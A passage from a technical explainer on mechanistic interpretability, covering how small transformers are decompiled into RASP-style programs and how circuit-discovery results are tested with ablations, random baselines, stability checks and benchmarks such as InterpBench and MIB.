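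Layer normalisation gets in the way of this expansion. It divides the stream by its own standard deviation, which depends on every term at once. Huang and colleagues therefore assume that a constant can replace that division:

$$\frac{x-\bar x}{\sqrt{\sigma^2(x)+\epsilon}}\,\gamma + \beta \quad\longrightarrow\quad (x-\bar x)\,\gamma' + \beta.$$

Here $\bar x$ and $\sigma^2(x)$ are the mean and variance of the stream's coordinates, $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero, and $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned. They prove that if the replacement is exact, the D-RASP program computes the same function as the transformer. In practice, they train the constants $\gamma'$ and check how closely the altered model follows the original.

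### Why the program grows so quickly

Each head makes an averaged copy of every variable it receives. If $v$ variables enter a layer, each head needs $v^2$ `select` instructions, one for each pairing, and $v$ `aggregate` instructions. With four heads, there are then $5v$ variables. The method also tries to split each MLP into separate functions of one variable each, which doubles the number to $10v$. For a transformer with four layers and four heads, the paper's formula gives these counts:

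| Part of the network | Variables entering | Lines added |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 2 | 34 |
| Layer 2 | 20 | 1,780 |
| Layer 3 | 200 | 161,800 |
| Layer 4 | 2,000 | 16,018,000 |
| Output | 20,000 | 20,002 |

The total is 16,201,616 lines. This program is an exact description of the linearised network, but nobody could read it.

### Cutting the program down

Huang and colleagues simplify the program in three stages. They begin by pruning it with trainable gates, much as edge pruning does for circuits. To avoid writing out millions of lines, they prune whole groups first and expand only the groups that remain.

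The next step is to try replacing each MLP function with a primitive, a simple operation from a prepared library. One primitive passes its input through unchanged. Another sets the largest entry of a list to 1 and the rest to 0, turning (0.2, 0.7, 0.1) into (0, 1, 0). A fitted matrix then converts the primitive's output into the form used by later instructions.

The last stage does the same for the matrices in `select` and `project`. For instance, the primitive `k==q` selects positions where two variables match, and `k==q-1` selects the position just before the current one. If no primitive works, the method looks for a sparse matrix of whole numbers. People interpret whatever remains by looking at heatmaps of inputs and outputs.

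Huang and colleagues score each program by match accuracy, the share of inputs on which it makes the same prediction as the model at every position that counts. They keep the shortest program that scores at least 90%. The measure is strict about each input, since a single wrong item in a long sorted list counts as a complete mismatch. But the threshold lets the program disagree with the model on up to a tenth of inputs, and the model may handle those inputs differently from the rest.

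### Finding the most frequent character

Huang and colleagues trained two transformers to name the most frequent character in a string. One had a single layer and the other had four, both with four heads per layer. Their full translations have 56 lines and 16,201,616 lines, and pruning reduced both to equivalent three-line programs. In simplified form, the program is:

```text
a1         = aggregate(s=[], v=token)
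logits1    = project(inp=a1, op=(inp==out))
prediction = softmax(logits1)
```

The empty list in the first line means no `select` scores are used, so every position has equal weight and `a1` holds the frequency of each character. The second line uses each frequency as the score of the corresponding output, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities without changing their order.

For the string "banana", leaving aside the markers at its start and end, the program calculates:

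| Character | Occurrences | Score | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 3 of 6 | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| n | 2 of 6 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| b | 1 of 6 | 0.17 | 0.28 |

The answer is "a". Repeating "banana" a hundred times doesn't change the frequencies, so the same program gives the same answer.

The two transformers were trained only on strings of up to 50 characters, but they were correct on 98.4% and 99.7% of strings between 101 and 150 characters long. The program always picks the most frequent character, so it describes how the transformers reach correct answers but doesn't explain their occasional errors.

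After pruning, ten one-layer models trained on this task from different random starts had seven different computation graphs among them, but all ten gave the same program. A program doesn't specify which head performs a computation, so it can show that two networks use the same method even when their circuits look different.

### Counting brackets

A second example needs more interpretation. The task is to read nested brackets, with "a" for opening and "b" for closing, and to list the symbols that may come next. No more than four brackets may be open at once.

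The program again starts by averaging over all positions, which gives the frequencies of "a", "b" and the start marker. A function of these frequencies then decides what is allowed. "b" may follow if there have been more "a"s than "b"s, and the string may end if the two are equal. Another "a" may follow if

$$\#a - \#b < 4 \times \#\mathrm{start}.$$

Averaging makes each symbol count for less as the string grows, so frequencies can't be compared with a fixed number of brackets. The start marker solves this problem. It appears exactly once, so its frequency always represents one symbol. After "aab", there are four symbols including the marker, and the frequencies are 2/4 for "a", 1/4 for "b" and 1/4 for the marker. The difference between "a" and "b" equals the marker's frequency, so it represents one bracket. This is enough to check all three conditions. Another "a" or a "b" may follow, but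 the string may not end yet.

This function wasn't a primitive. The researchers worked out the rule from its behaviour on sample inputs, as they did for part of a program that sorts numbers. The extraction was automatic, but understanding the result took some human work.

### Which transformers could be decompiled

These experiments are based on a conjecture from earlier theoretical work that a transformer trained on short inputs will also handle long ones if the task has a short RASP program. If so, models that generalise to longer inputs are the most likely to contain such programs. For each task, Huang and colleagues trained many models on inputs of up to about 50 tokens and kept the one that did best on inputs of up to 150. The table counts these best models.

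| Type of task | Models that generalised | Of these, decompiled | Models that did not generalise | Of these, decompiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic | 8 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Formal languages | 14 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

The algorithmic failures were copying strings with repeated symbols, adding binary numbers and computing parity. MIPS had extracted short programs for the last two from recurrent networks. A plausible reason is that a recurrent network can update a single bit at every step, while a transformer has to combine the whole string in a fixed number of layers. An architecture may therefore fail to learn a task even when a short program can solve it.

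The link between decompilability and generalisation was less consistent when the researchers trained ten models per task from different random starts. On a task that requires finding the more common bit in each of three interleaved bit strings, two models could be decompiled although none of the ten reached 90% accuracy on the longest inputs. On copying strings in which no pair of neighbouring symbols repeats, all ten generalised but only seven could be decompiled.

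### Does a failure mean there is no short program?

Huang and colleagues argue that nobody should expect a short program from a model that doesn't generalise, and that failing to extract one is a finding about the model. They accept that the method can also miss an existing program, for instance if normalisation can't be made linear or an MLP can't be split, but they think this is uncommon.

The method may have missed short programs in some of the models trained on formal languages. All five models that generalised but couldn't be decompiled depended on the original layer normalisation. One of them handled nested brackets with a limit of three. It was perfect at every length tested, and the method succeeded for limits of two, four and twelve. A short program for this task exists, because changing the 4 in the rule above to a 3 produces one. Another model was perfect on strings that never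 contain three zeros in a row, a task that only requires checking the last two symbols. These models may use some other procedure, or they may run a short program that relies on normalisation.

Models that don't generalise may be hard to decompile partly because the program has to match their erratic behaviour on long inputs. Huang and colleagues tested this with six models that were at least 99.4% accurate on short inputs but did badly on long ones. When the program only had to match the model on short inputs, they could decompile three of the six. For the other three, match accuracy stayed close to zero once normalisation was linear.

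They also pruned the models that had failed the linear test with normalisation left intact. Most still needed a dense graph to reach 90%. This makes it more likely that many of these models really compute in a tangled way, but it isn't conclusive, because a dense graph can also mean that the search is using the wrong pieces, as with induction in GPT-2 small.

### How much the library assumes

The method does not require a hypothesis about how a particular model solves its task, but D-RASP and its library reflect general expectations about what transformers do. A primitive that looks one position back is useful because researchers already know that many transformers do this. The copying program at the start of this section consists entirely of primitives and matches the induction mechanism that people had found by hand.

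A primitive from the library can replace part of the program only if match accuracy stays at 90% or above, so an unfamiliar operation would remain as a fitted matrix or function, as the bracket rule did. A familiar primitive could still pass this test while hiding a small difference from the operation it replaces. A missing primitive makes a simple algorithm look complicated. MIPS has a similar limitation with whole numbers, because it finds a formula for a nonlinear function only if its ten operations can express one within six symbols. Its template also supplies the loop in advance.

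### Networks designed to be readable

Another approach is to change the architecture so that the trained network is already close to a program. *Learning Transformer Programs* (2023) trains modified transformers that convert directly into code, so people can use ordinary debugging tools on it. These networks had trouble learning tasks with longer inputs, and some of the programs were complicated and hard to follow.

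*Weights to Code* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) developed this idea into the Discrete Transformer. Its residual stream is a list of separate numbers, and each component adds new entries to the list instead of changing the old ones. An attention head copies one number from one position. Each small MLP reads two numbers and produces a third. At the start of training, each component reads a soft mixture of possible inputs, and a temperature setting gradually sharpens the mixture until the component uses specific inputs.

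To extract a program, Zhang and colleagues test only two explicit hypotheses about each head: that it copies from a fixed distance back, or that it picks the largest or smallest value in a recent window. Heads that fitted neither pattern were negligible or redundant on these tasks. For each MLP, they use symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits the recorded inputs and outputs.

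On a task that asks whether exactly one of the last two bits is 1, the extracted code contains constants such as 3.57 and −0.41. Algebraic simplification reduces it to

$$y_t = x_t + x_{t-1} - 2x_t x_{t-1}.$$

Two zeros give 0, a single 1 gives 1, and two ones give $1 + 1 - 2 = 0$, as they should.

Zhang and colleagues compared their programs with those of MIPS on 24 tasks with whole-number answers. Their programs were perfect to two decimal places on 20 tasks, and MIPS solved 21. Zhang and colleagues had left out tasks whose rules their formula search couldn't express, such as recognising palindromes. Unlike MIPS, the Discrete Transformer also handles continuous quantities. On five such tasks, including a moving average and the height of a falling object, the programs' typical error was below 0.01.

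The architecture also affects which algorithm the network learns. To find the larger of two numbers, the Discrete Transformer normally learned $x_{t-1} + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_t - x_{t-1})$. When Zhang and colleagues removed the MLPs, it used a head that copies the larger value. For a simulated spring, it usually learned

$$y_t = y_{t-1} - y_{t-2} + x_t.$$

When the last two outputs were hidden, the network learned $y_t = -y_{t-3} + x_t + x_{t-1}$ instead. Applying the first rule to $y_{t-1}$ and substituting gives the second, so both are correct. Programs from such a network are a good way to discover how a task can be done, but they are weak evidence about how an ordinary transformer does it.

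Deep distilling, which Blazek, Venkatesh and Lin introduced in 2024, also depends on a special architecture. It trains what they call an essence neural network, then condenses its parameters into code that can contain loops and nested conditions.

### Large language models

Huang and colleagues haven't tried their method on a large language model. Their transformers have at most four layers, are each trained on one task, and use GPT-2's position encoding, which most current models don't use. By the paper's formula, a full translation of GPT-2 small would have more than $10^{26}$ lines, even without splitting the MLPs. The method never writes out the full program, but nobody knows whether pruning in groups would still work at that scale.

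Normalisation may be less of an obstacle. Huang and colleagues cite work in which fine-tuning made language models satisfy the linear assumption with little loss of performance. But a program extracted after fine-tuning would describe the fine-tuned model, so researchers would need to check it against the original.

Huang and colleagues doubt that a whole language model could be reduced to a short program, given how much grammar and general knowledge it has to store. They think it more likely that a model contains short programs for particular tasks, since real language models have induction heads that work like the copying program. To look for such a program, a researcher would first have to choose the task and the inputs, as in a circuit search.

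## Testing a result by intervening on the network

A circuit search returns a subgraph, or circuit, even if it misrepresents how the network works. Researchers check the circuit by changing the network and comparing the effect with what they would expect if the circuit were correct. They need several tests, because a circuit can pass any one of them without describing the algorithm.

The table lists seven tests in a sensible order and shows which ones appear in two sets of checks from 2026. Khadka applied three validity checks to the circuits from MechRL. CircuitKIT, a library by Seth and colleagues, scores circuits on six criteria and an optional seventh.

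| Test | What the researcher does | MechRL check | CircuitKIT criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | Keeps the circuit and replaces the rest | None (part of the reward) | Causal patching; ablation faithfulness |
| Necessity | Removes the circuit and keeps the rest | Necessity | None |
| Random comparison | Scores random structures of equal size | Specificity | Baseline comparison |
| Held-out inputs | Scores the circuit on prompts the search didn't use | None | Robustness; generalization |
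| Stability | Repeats the search with new seeds and data | None | Stability |
| Worst-case inputs | Looks for prompts where circuit and network disagree most | None | None |
| New edit | Predicts the effect of a change the search never made | None | Intervention reliability (optional) |

MechRL's third check, recovery of known components, works only where people have already analysed the behaviour.

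### Sufficiency and the connections a test keeps

The faithfulness score measures sufficiency. A high score shows that the circuit can produce the behaviour while the rest of the network carries replacement signals. It doesn't show that the network depends on the circuit, or that no other circuit could produce the behaviour.

The score also depends on which edges a study keeps. Many studies keep every outgoing edge of any component that has at least one edge in the circuit. Bayat Makou and colleagues call this source-level evaluation and contrast it with edge-level evaluation, which keeps only the edges in the circuit.

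A graph with four edges shows the difference. The embedding E sends 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. Component A copies E, and component B copies A. The output is three times the signal from A plus the signal from B, so it is 4 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. Suppose a search returns E→A, A→B and B→output, but misses A→output.

| What the test keeps | Signal on A→output | Output | Faithfulness |
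|---|---|---|---|
| All outgoing edges of E, A and B | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Only the three listed edges | 0 | 1 | 0.25 |

The source-level test gives a perfect score because it puts back the edge that the search missed. The test is therefore acceptable for a claim about which components matter, but not for a claim about how they are connected.

The gap can be just as large in real models. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested the edges that ACDC selected under all five input conditions of their copying task. With only those edges, accuracy ranged from 0.12 to 0.62 across five Pythia models. With all outgoing edges of the same components, it ranged from 0.51 to 0.99. The difference was 22 percentage points in the smallest model and 85 in the largest.

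Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) encountered the same distinction in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* when they converted circuits from InterpBench, a benchmark of small transformers with known circuits. The benchmark keeps whole components. One of its circuits lists 30 edges, but reproducing its output took 587 edges.

### Zeros, averages and values from other prompts

The replacement signals can change which circuit looks best. Suppose the output is the sum of three components, U, V and W, and each of three circuits omits one of them. The averages below come from a wider set of prompts.

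| Component | Clean prompt | Counterfactual prompt | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| U | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| V | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| W | 1 | 0 | −2 |

The full output on the clean prompt is 6, and the best circuit is the one that stays closest to it:

| Circuit | Counterfactual values | Averages | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omits U | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| Omits V | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Omits W | 5 | 3 | 5 |

The circuits rank differently under each kind of ablation. The circuit without U scores perfectly under the first two because U sends the same signal on every prompt, but it ranks last under zero ablation, which removes that signal.

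Seth and colleagues found similar disagreements in GPT-2 small. They ran six search methods on indirect object identification and scored each circuit with counterfactual values and with zeros. They also counted how many of the 15 attention heads in the hand-built circuit appeared among each method's 15 highest-ranked components. One of the methods, CD-T, splits activations into relevant and irrelevant parts, and another, IBCircuit, trains a mask to limit information.

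| Search method | Score with counterfactual values | Score with zeros | Known heads found |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 1.00 | 0.88 | 9 |
| EAP-IG | 1.00 | 0.70 | 9 |
| EAP-GP | 1.00 | 0.22 | 10 |
| CD-T | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0 |
| IBCircuit | 0.49 | 0.71 | 5 |
| ACDC | 0.21 | 0.04 | 2 |

EAP-GP ties for first place when the intervention uses counterfactual values and comes fifth when it uses zeros. CD-T has the best score with zeros but finds none of the known heads, since 12 of its 15 top-ranked components are MLPs. ACDC's low scores are partly an artefact of the comparison, which forced its edges into a fixed number of components.

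Ablating with counterfactual values tests whether a circuit explains the difference between two prompts, while ablating with zeros also penalises the circuit for leaving out signals that are the same in both. Neither method is simply the correct one. Zeros can also break the model. In the three largest Pythia models, the circuits that Bayat Makou and colleagues had found with counterfactual values fell to near-chance accuracy with zeros. It is best to choose the ablation before seeing the scores and to report results for at least one other.

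### Necessity

To test whether a circuit is necessary for a behaviour, a researcher ablates the circuit and leaves the rest of the network intact. Khadka did this for seven behaviours that the MechRL agent had not trained on, and faithfulness fell to between −0.05 and 0.04. Bayat Makou and colleagues did the same for 75 circuits. Accuracy fell to zero for 69 of them, and to at most one correct answer in 225 for the other six.

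Passing this test shows that the behaviour depends on something in the circuit, but the circuit may be incomplete. In the four-edge graph, everything goes through E→A, so removing the three listed edges reduces the output to 0 even though the circuit omits the most important connection to the output. A circuit containing only E→A would also pass. So would one padded with useless edges, unless the researcher also removes edges one at a time to see whether each is needed.

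A circuit can also be sufficient without being necessary, if another pathway can produce the behaviour without it. The circuit then fails the necessity test, and the failure reveals a backup pathway that the circuit does not include.

### Random circuits and hypothesis tests

A large enough subgraph may preserve a behaviour no matter which edges it contains, so researchers compare a circuit with random ones of the same size. In Khadka's specificity check, random subgraphs had a faithfulness of 0.00 for all seven new behaviours. Bayat Makou and colleagues drew 100 random subgraphs for each of their circuits, and each circuit outperformed all 100.

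This comparison can serve as a formal hypothesis test. The null hypothesis is that the circuit is no better than a random draw. If that were true, it would come first among 101 candidates about 1% of the time, so coming first is evidence against it. CircuitKIT instead reports how far the circuit's score $y$ lies from the random average $\bar y_{\mathrm{rand}}$, in units of the random scores' standard deviation $\sigma_{\mathrm{rand}}$:

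$$z = \frac{y - \bar y_{\mathrm{rand}}}{\sigma_{\mathrm{rand}}}.$$

For example, a circuit that scores 2.6 when random circuits average 0.4 with a standard deviation of 0.5 has a $z$ of 4.4. CircuitKIT also reports the ratio of the circuit's score to the random average, which can help interpret a high faithfulness score. On indirect object identification, the circuits for Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-2-2B both had a perfect causal-patching score, but the Llama circuit did 7.2 times as well as a random subgraph and the Gemma circuit only 1.2 times as well.

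Random subgraphs are often easy to beat because they seldom contain a complete path. If a random subgraph keeps 3% of the edges, the chance that it contains a particular three-edge path is about $0.03^3$, or 0.003%. A harder comparison starts from the circuit itself and swaps some of its edges for others. Geng and colleagues did this with the hand-built circuit for indirect object identification, which has 963 edges and matched the full model's answer on 99.0% of new prompts. Average agreement fell to 94.7% after 48 random swaps and to 66.2% after 193. Beating random subgraphs therefore doesn't show that every edge in a circuit is right.

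MechRL's recovery check would also be more informative with a comparison to random circuits of the same size. For the six new behaviours with published circuits, the agent's circuits contained 42 of the 44 components that researchers had identified. But these circuits had between 480 and 1,175 edges, enough to include many of GPT-2 small's 156 heads and MLPs by chance.

Hypothesis tests can also address more specific claims, such as whether circuits for subject-verb agreement work best on nouns from the frequency range used to find them. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested this with three ranges and three repeated searches. If the ranges don't matter, shuffling their labels within each repetition should fairly often produce an advantage as large as the real one. The labels can be ordered six ways in each repetition, which gives $6^3 = 216$ combinations. In Pythia-410M, the real labels gave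 the largest advantage of all 216, so the p-value was 1/216, or 0.005, and 0.023 after a correction for testing five models. The advantage was statistically reliable, but at 1.9 percentage points it was too small to suggest a separate mechanism.

Geng and colleagues also cite statistical tests by Shi and colleagues (2024), which examine whether a circuit preserves the behaviour, whether the behaviour is localised in the circuit, and whether the circuit is minimal. Bayat Makou and colleagues report that many published circuits fail strict tests of both sufficiency and necessity.

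### Held-out inputs

Scoring a circuit on new prompts checks whether it fits more than the examples used in the search. Published circuits vary widely on this test. Geng and colleagues found that a hand-built circuit for acronyms agreed with the full model on 87.7% of answers to new prompts, while one for Python documentation agreed on 34.0%.

New prompts from the same template are the easiest version. CircuitKIT's robustness criterion changes the prompts, for instance by paraphrasing them or adding an irrelevant sentence, and divides the circuit's new score by its original one. Its generalization criterion uses a related task, such as indirect object identification across two sentences instead of one:

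$$T = \frac{F_{\mathrm{target}}}{F_{\mathrm{source}}}.$$

A circuit with a faithfulness of 0.8 on the original task and 0.6 on the related one has a $T$ of 0.75. By default, though, CircuitKIT computes this ratio from raw task scores, so $T$ may be low only because the full model also scores lower on the related task.

Results can also depend on the direction of the transfer. In Pythia-1.4B, copying circuits found with rarer words were 92.1% accurate on common words, while circuits found with common words were 71.7% accurate on rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this asymmetry to circuit size rather than specialisation, because the circuits for rarer words were larger. On subject-verb agreement, where they were not consistently larger, the direction reversed in four of the five models. A circuit that works on one kind of input may therefore fail on another even if the network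 uses the same algorithm for both.

### When faithfulness prefers the worse circuit

Geng and colleagues tested whether faithfulness picks the better of two circuits of equal size. Their faithfulness score $F$ is the negative KL divergence from the full model on one set of prompts. For most tasks, their measure of behaviour $Q$ is how often the circuit gives the same answer as the full model on another set. For year spans, it is how often the circuit names a valid year. They call a pair misranked when circuit $B$ behaves better but circuit $W$ has the higher score:

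$$Q(B) > Q(W), \qquad F(W) > F(B).$$

This can happen because the two metrics measure different things. Suppose the full model gives "Mary" a probability of 0.55 and "John" 0.45. A circuit that gives them 0.49 and 0.51 has a divergence of only 0.007 but ranks the wrong name first. A circuit that gives them 0.95 and 0.05 ranks the right name first but has a divergence of 0.69.

In controlled experiments, Geng and colleagues generated candidate circuits by automatically editing known ones, so the errors they found could not come from a search method. They used four tasks in pretrained language models and ten from InterpBench. For each task they swapped one component, or between 5% and 75% of the circuit, and repeated each edit with 30 random seeds. When the replacement values came from other prompts, faithfulness scores misranked 4.4% to 7.8% of candidate pairs on the language-model tasks and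 0.7% to 16.3% on the InterpBench tasks. Using zeros instead raised the rate on the year-span task from 4.4% to 53.4%, and the circuits wrongly ranked higher did worse than their counterparts by an average of 25.5 percentage points.

The next experiment used EAP, EAP-IG, ACDC and Edge-SP, which trains a mask over the edges. Each method ran with 30 seeds on each of the 14 tasks, producing 1,680 circuits in total. The table gives the share of circuit pairs from the same method that were misranked on the four language-model tasks.

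| Search method | Values from other prompts | Averages | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 23.1% | 44.1% |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 46.2% | 37.6% |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 25.2% | 39.9% |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% | 18.8% | 42.9% |

Random ranking would misrank about half the pairs. With values from other prompts, scoring by logit difference misranked 16.4% of all these pairs and scoring by difference in probability misranked 17.6%, only slightly better than the 18.0% for KL divergence.

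Many of the errors in the first column are small. The wrongly preferred circuits did worse by an average of 0.9 to 2.0 points, depending on the method. Each circuit was tested on 100 prompts with three sets of replacement values, so on a task with one answer per prompt, a point is three answers out of 300. Some of these reversals could be chance differences between nearly equal circuits. The larger ones are less likely to be due to chance. In the controlled experiments on language models, the wrongly preferred circuit did worse by at least 5 points in 333 of the 2,879 reversals with values from other prompts.

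The high rates for zeros are harder to interpret because $Q$ always uses values from other prompts. These rates show that the two ablations disagree, but not that the one used for $Q$ is right. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that a circuit can match the model's answers without recovering its mechanism.

They trace the misranking to what they call context distortion. Replacing the signals outside a circuit changes the inputs to the components inside it, so those components compute under unusual conditions. To test this, they selected 100 pairs of circuits that were misranked on both the original prompts and new ones. They then restored some of the excluded signals to their normal values in both circuits, trying up to 50 random selections per pair. In 96 cases, at least one selection corrected the ranking on both sets of prompts. In 60 cases, restoring about 5% of the groups of excluded connections,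 typically 17 connections into one component, was enough.

This is good evidence that replacement signals contribute to the errors. It doesn't provide a better score, because the restored signals may carry information the circuit couldn't compute by itself. But a small difference in faithfulness is a poor reason to prefer one circuit to another.

### Stability across seeds and data samples

Repeating the search with different random seeds or examples shows how much the circuit depends on them. The usual measure is the Jaccard overlap, the number of shared edges divided by the number that appear in either circuit. Two 100-edge circuits that share 60 edges have an overlap of 60/140, or 0.43. CircuitKIT also compares the rankings of all components, which avoids choosing a cutoff.

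The overlap needs a baseline, because large circuits share edges by chance. Two random circuits that each keep half the network's edges have an expected overlap of about one third. Overlap also depends on the units compared. Seth and colleagues report overlaps of 0.80 to 0.92 for EAP-IG across six models and two tasks, but they compared whole heads and MLPs, which leave less room for disagreement than individual edges.

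With ACDC, only 21% to 27% of edges appeared in all three repeated searches on Pythia-1.4B, yet the circuits were almost equally accurate on one another's test data. The edge list therefore isn't unique, but a circuit may still work. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend running at least three searches, or five for models with a billion parameters or more, and keeping the edges that most searches select. This takes a lot of computation; their 75 circuits for the copying task required about 736 GPU-hours.

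A method can make the same mistake every time, so stable results aren't necessarily correct. Geng and colleagues ran EAP-IG 30 times on the acronym task and got only four distinct circuits. These agreed with the full model on an average of 83.0% of answers, compared with 87.7% for the hand-built circuit.

### Worst-case inputs

An average can hide a complete failure on some prompts. If a circuit's divergence is 0.01 on 99 prompts and 5 on one, the average is only 0.06. Researchers should report the worst cases as well as the average, and look for prompts that make the circuit fail.

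Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) searched for inputs on which published circuits diverge from the full model. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite this work as finding that the circuit for indirect object identification can fail systematically, even on harmless inputs. If a circuit passes such a search, that shows only that the search found no serious failure among the inputs it covered. The search also tests for a different weakness than the adversary in VPD, which looks for damaging combinations of ablations.

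### Predicting an edit that the search did not use

When a search selects edges by measuring the effects of patching them, good results on similar patches are unsurprising. A more informative test is to describe what the circuit's parts do, use that description to predict the effect of a different change to the network, and then make the change.

Bayat Makou and colleagues made this kind of edit in their small transformers, which either copy from the prompt or answer from memory. If attention handles copying and the MLPs handle memory, disabling the attention heads in the last three layers should harm only copying, and disabling the MLPs there should harm only memory. Six of the seven models that had learned both rules showed this pattern. General damage to a model would have harmed both rules, so the two results are much stronger evidence together than either is alone. The researchers made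 these edits before searching for circuits, so they had independent evidence to compare with the search results.

CircuitKIT's optional seventh criterion measures whether an edit guided by a circuit keeps working when researchers repeat the search. It combines the agreement between component rankings, $R_1$, the size of the edit's effect, $R_2$, and the consistency of that effect, $R_3$:

$$RI = \frac{3}{1/R_1 + 1/R_2 + 1/R_3}.$$

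Scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 have an ordinary average of 0.63 but give an index of 0.25, so one low score pulls the index down even when the others are high. The index doesn't test whether a researcher predicted the result of an edit, and an edit can be reliable even if nobody understands why it works. Seth and colleagues leave measuring the index at scale to future work.

A successful prediction supports an interpretation of the circuit only over rival interpretations that imply a different result. For example, removing a network's circular representations wouldn't distinguish the Clock algorithm from the Pizza algorithm, because the network would stop adding correctly whichever one it used.

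## Testing a method on networks whose algorithm is known

Ablations and held-out prompts can expose a wrong circuit, but they don't measure how often a search method makes mistakes. To measure that, researchers need cases where they already know the right answer. Circuits that people worked out by hand are unreliable for this purpose, since some, such as the one for Python documentation, often disagree with the full model on new prompts. Researchers therefore also choose an algorithm first and then make a network that runs it.

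### Building a network around an algorithm

The most direct way to get a network with a known algorithm is to write its weights. In 2023, Lindner and colleagues released Tracr, a compiler that turns RASP programs into working transformers.

Suppose a program computes the fraction of tokens so far that are "a". A compiler can reserve one entry of the residual stream to mark whether the current token is "a" and a second for the result. The embedding sets the first entry to 1 for "a" and 0 otherwise. One attention head has query and key weights of zero, so it attends equally to every position up to the current one, and it writes the average of the first entry into the second. After "a b a a", the second entry holds 0.75. The correct circuit runs from the embedding through this head to the output, because the rest of the network does nothing.

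TracrBench extends this approach to more programs. InterpBench, by Gupta and colleagues, instead trains transformers to follow a given causal structure, and *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) describes the resulting networks as more realistic than compiled ones. Suppose a program adds three numbers and stores the sum of the first two in a variable $z$, which the researchers assign to one head. On the input (2, 3, 4), $z$ is 5 and the answer is 9, while on (1, 1, 5), $z$ is 2. Copying $z$ from the second run into the first changes the program's answer to 6. Training copies the head's activation in the same way and penalises the network unless its answer also becomes 6. It also copies activations in components outside the intended circuit and penalises any change in the output.

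In toy models, researchers usually plant a mechanism through the training data, as Huang and Hahn did with their two groups of features. The algorithm is less certain than in a compiled network, because training may find an unintended solution. Researchers therefore need to confirm the planted mechanism by ablation before they run a search, as Bayat Makou and colleagues did.

### Precision and recall over edges

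Let $C^*$ be the known circuit and $\hat C$ the set of edges that a method returns. Then

$$\mathrm{precision} = \frac{|\hat C \cap C^*|}{|\hat C|}, \qquad \mathrm{recall} = \frac{|\hat C \cap C^*|}{|C^*|}.$$

Precision falls when the method includes edges outside the known circuit, and recall falls when it misses edges in the circuit. Suppose a network has ten edges, four of them in the known circuit, and a method ranks those four first, second, fourth and seventh.

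| Edges kept | Known edges among them | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 2 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Top 4 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Top 7 | 4 | 0.57 | 1.00 |
| All 10 | 4 | 0.40 | 1.00 |

Researchers can avoid choosing a cutoff by calculating how often an edge in the known circuit ranks above an edge outside it. Here that happens in 20 of the 24 pairs, for a score of 0.83. A random ranking would average 0.5.

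The known circuit has to be described in the same units as the method's output. One InterpBench circuit needs 587 edges, but the benchmark lists 30, so a search that returned exactly the 587 would have a precision of 5% when scored against that list.

Researchers can also use known circuits to check the faithfulness score. Geng and colleagues compared the known circuits of ten InterpBench networks with altered versions of the same size. When replacement values came from other prompts, an altered circuit that behaved worse got a better faithfulness score than the known circuit in at most 9.3% of pairs on any network, and the average loss in behaviour was at most 0.34 percentage points. When the replacement values were zeros, the rate reached 77.2% on one network. On another, where the rate was 71.7%, the altered circuits that wrongly scored better agreed with the network's answers 61 percentage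 points less often than the known circuit did.

### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Mueller and colleagues' Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) compares methods on four pretrained language models: GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. Its tasks are indirect object identification, two-digit addition and subtraction, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and school science questions. It uses a model for a task only if the model is at least 75% accurate on that task. Its two tracks evaluate methods for finding circuits and methods for finding causal variables.

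Nobody knows the true circuits in these models, so the circuit track mostly grades faithfulness instead of precision and recall. Let $f(k)$ be the faithfulness of the circuit that keeps a proportion $k$ of the edges. MIB summarises it with two scores, the circuit performance ratio (CPR) and the circuit-model distance (CMD):

$$\mathrm{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(k)\,dk, \qquad \mathrm{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1-f(k)|\,dk.$$

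A higher CPR is better, while a lower CMD means a closer match to the full model. If faithfulness were 0 for the smaller half of the circuits and 2 for the larger half, CPR would be 1, the same as for a perfect match at every size. CMD would also be 1, whereas a perfect match would give 0.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of an open competition on MIB. One team's ensemble averages the edge scores from three variants of EAP and from edge pruning. Another team's method discards edges whose scores change sign when it resamples the training data, then optimises which of the remaining edges to keep. A third team's method, IPE, measures the effect of whole paths from input to output. The table compares these methods with EAP-IG on three combinations of model and task, giving CPR first and CMD second.

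| Method | Indirect object, GPT-2 | Indirect object, Qwen | Multiple choice, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG | 1.85; 0.03 | 1.63; 0.02 | 1.16; 0.08 |
| Ensemble | 2.43; 0.03 | 1.88; 0.02 | 1.19; 0.04 |
| Stable edges | 1.89; 0.02 | 1.71; 0.01 | 1.04; 0.08 |
| IPE | 2.24; 0.02 | 0.35; 0.57 | 0.45; not reported |

The ensemble has the best CPR in all three columns, but the differences in CMD are mostly 0.01 or 0.02. No method is best in every case. For example, on multiple-choice questions in Llama, the stable-edge method had a CMD of 0.45, compared with 0.14 for EAP-IG. In 2026, Arora and colleagues tested RelP, the gradient method from their work on neurons, on five Llama tasks. RelP had the best CMD on three tasks and the second best on the other two.

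### The 2026 leader and the problem with its score

Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka attribution*, introduced the method that led the circuit leaderboard in September 2026. Their method, MAttr, learns one score $s_i$ for each component and so ranks them all in a single training run. At every step it picks a random budget $k$ and partly restores each component by

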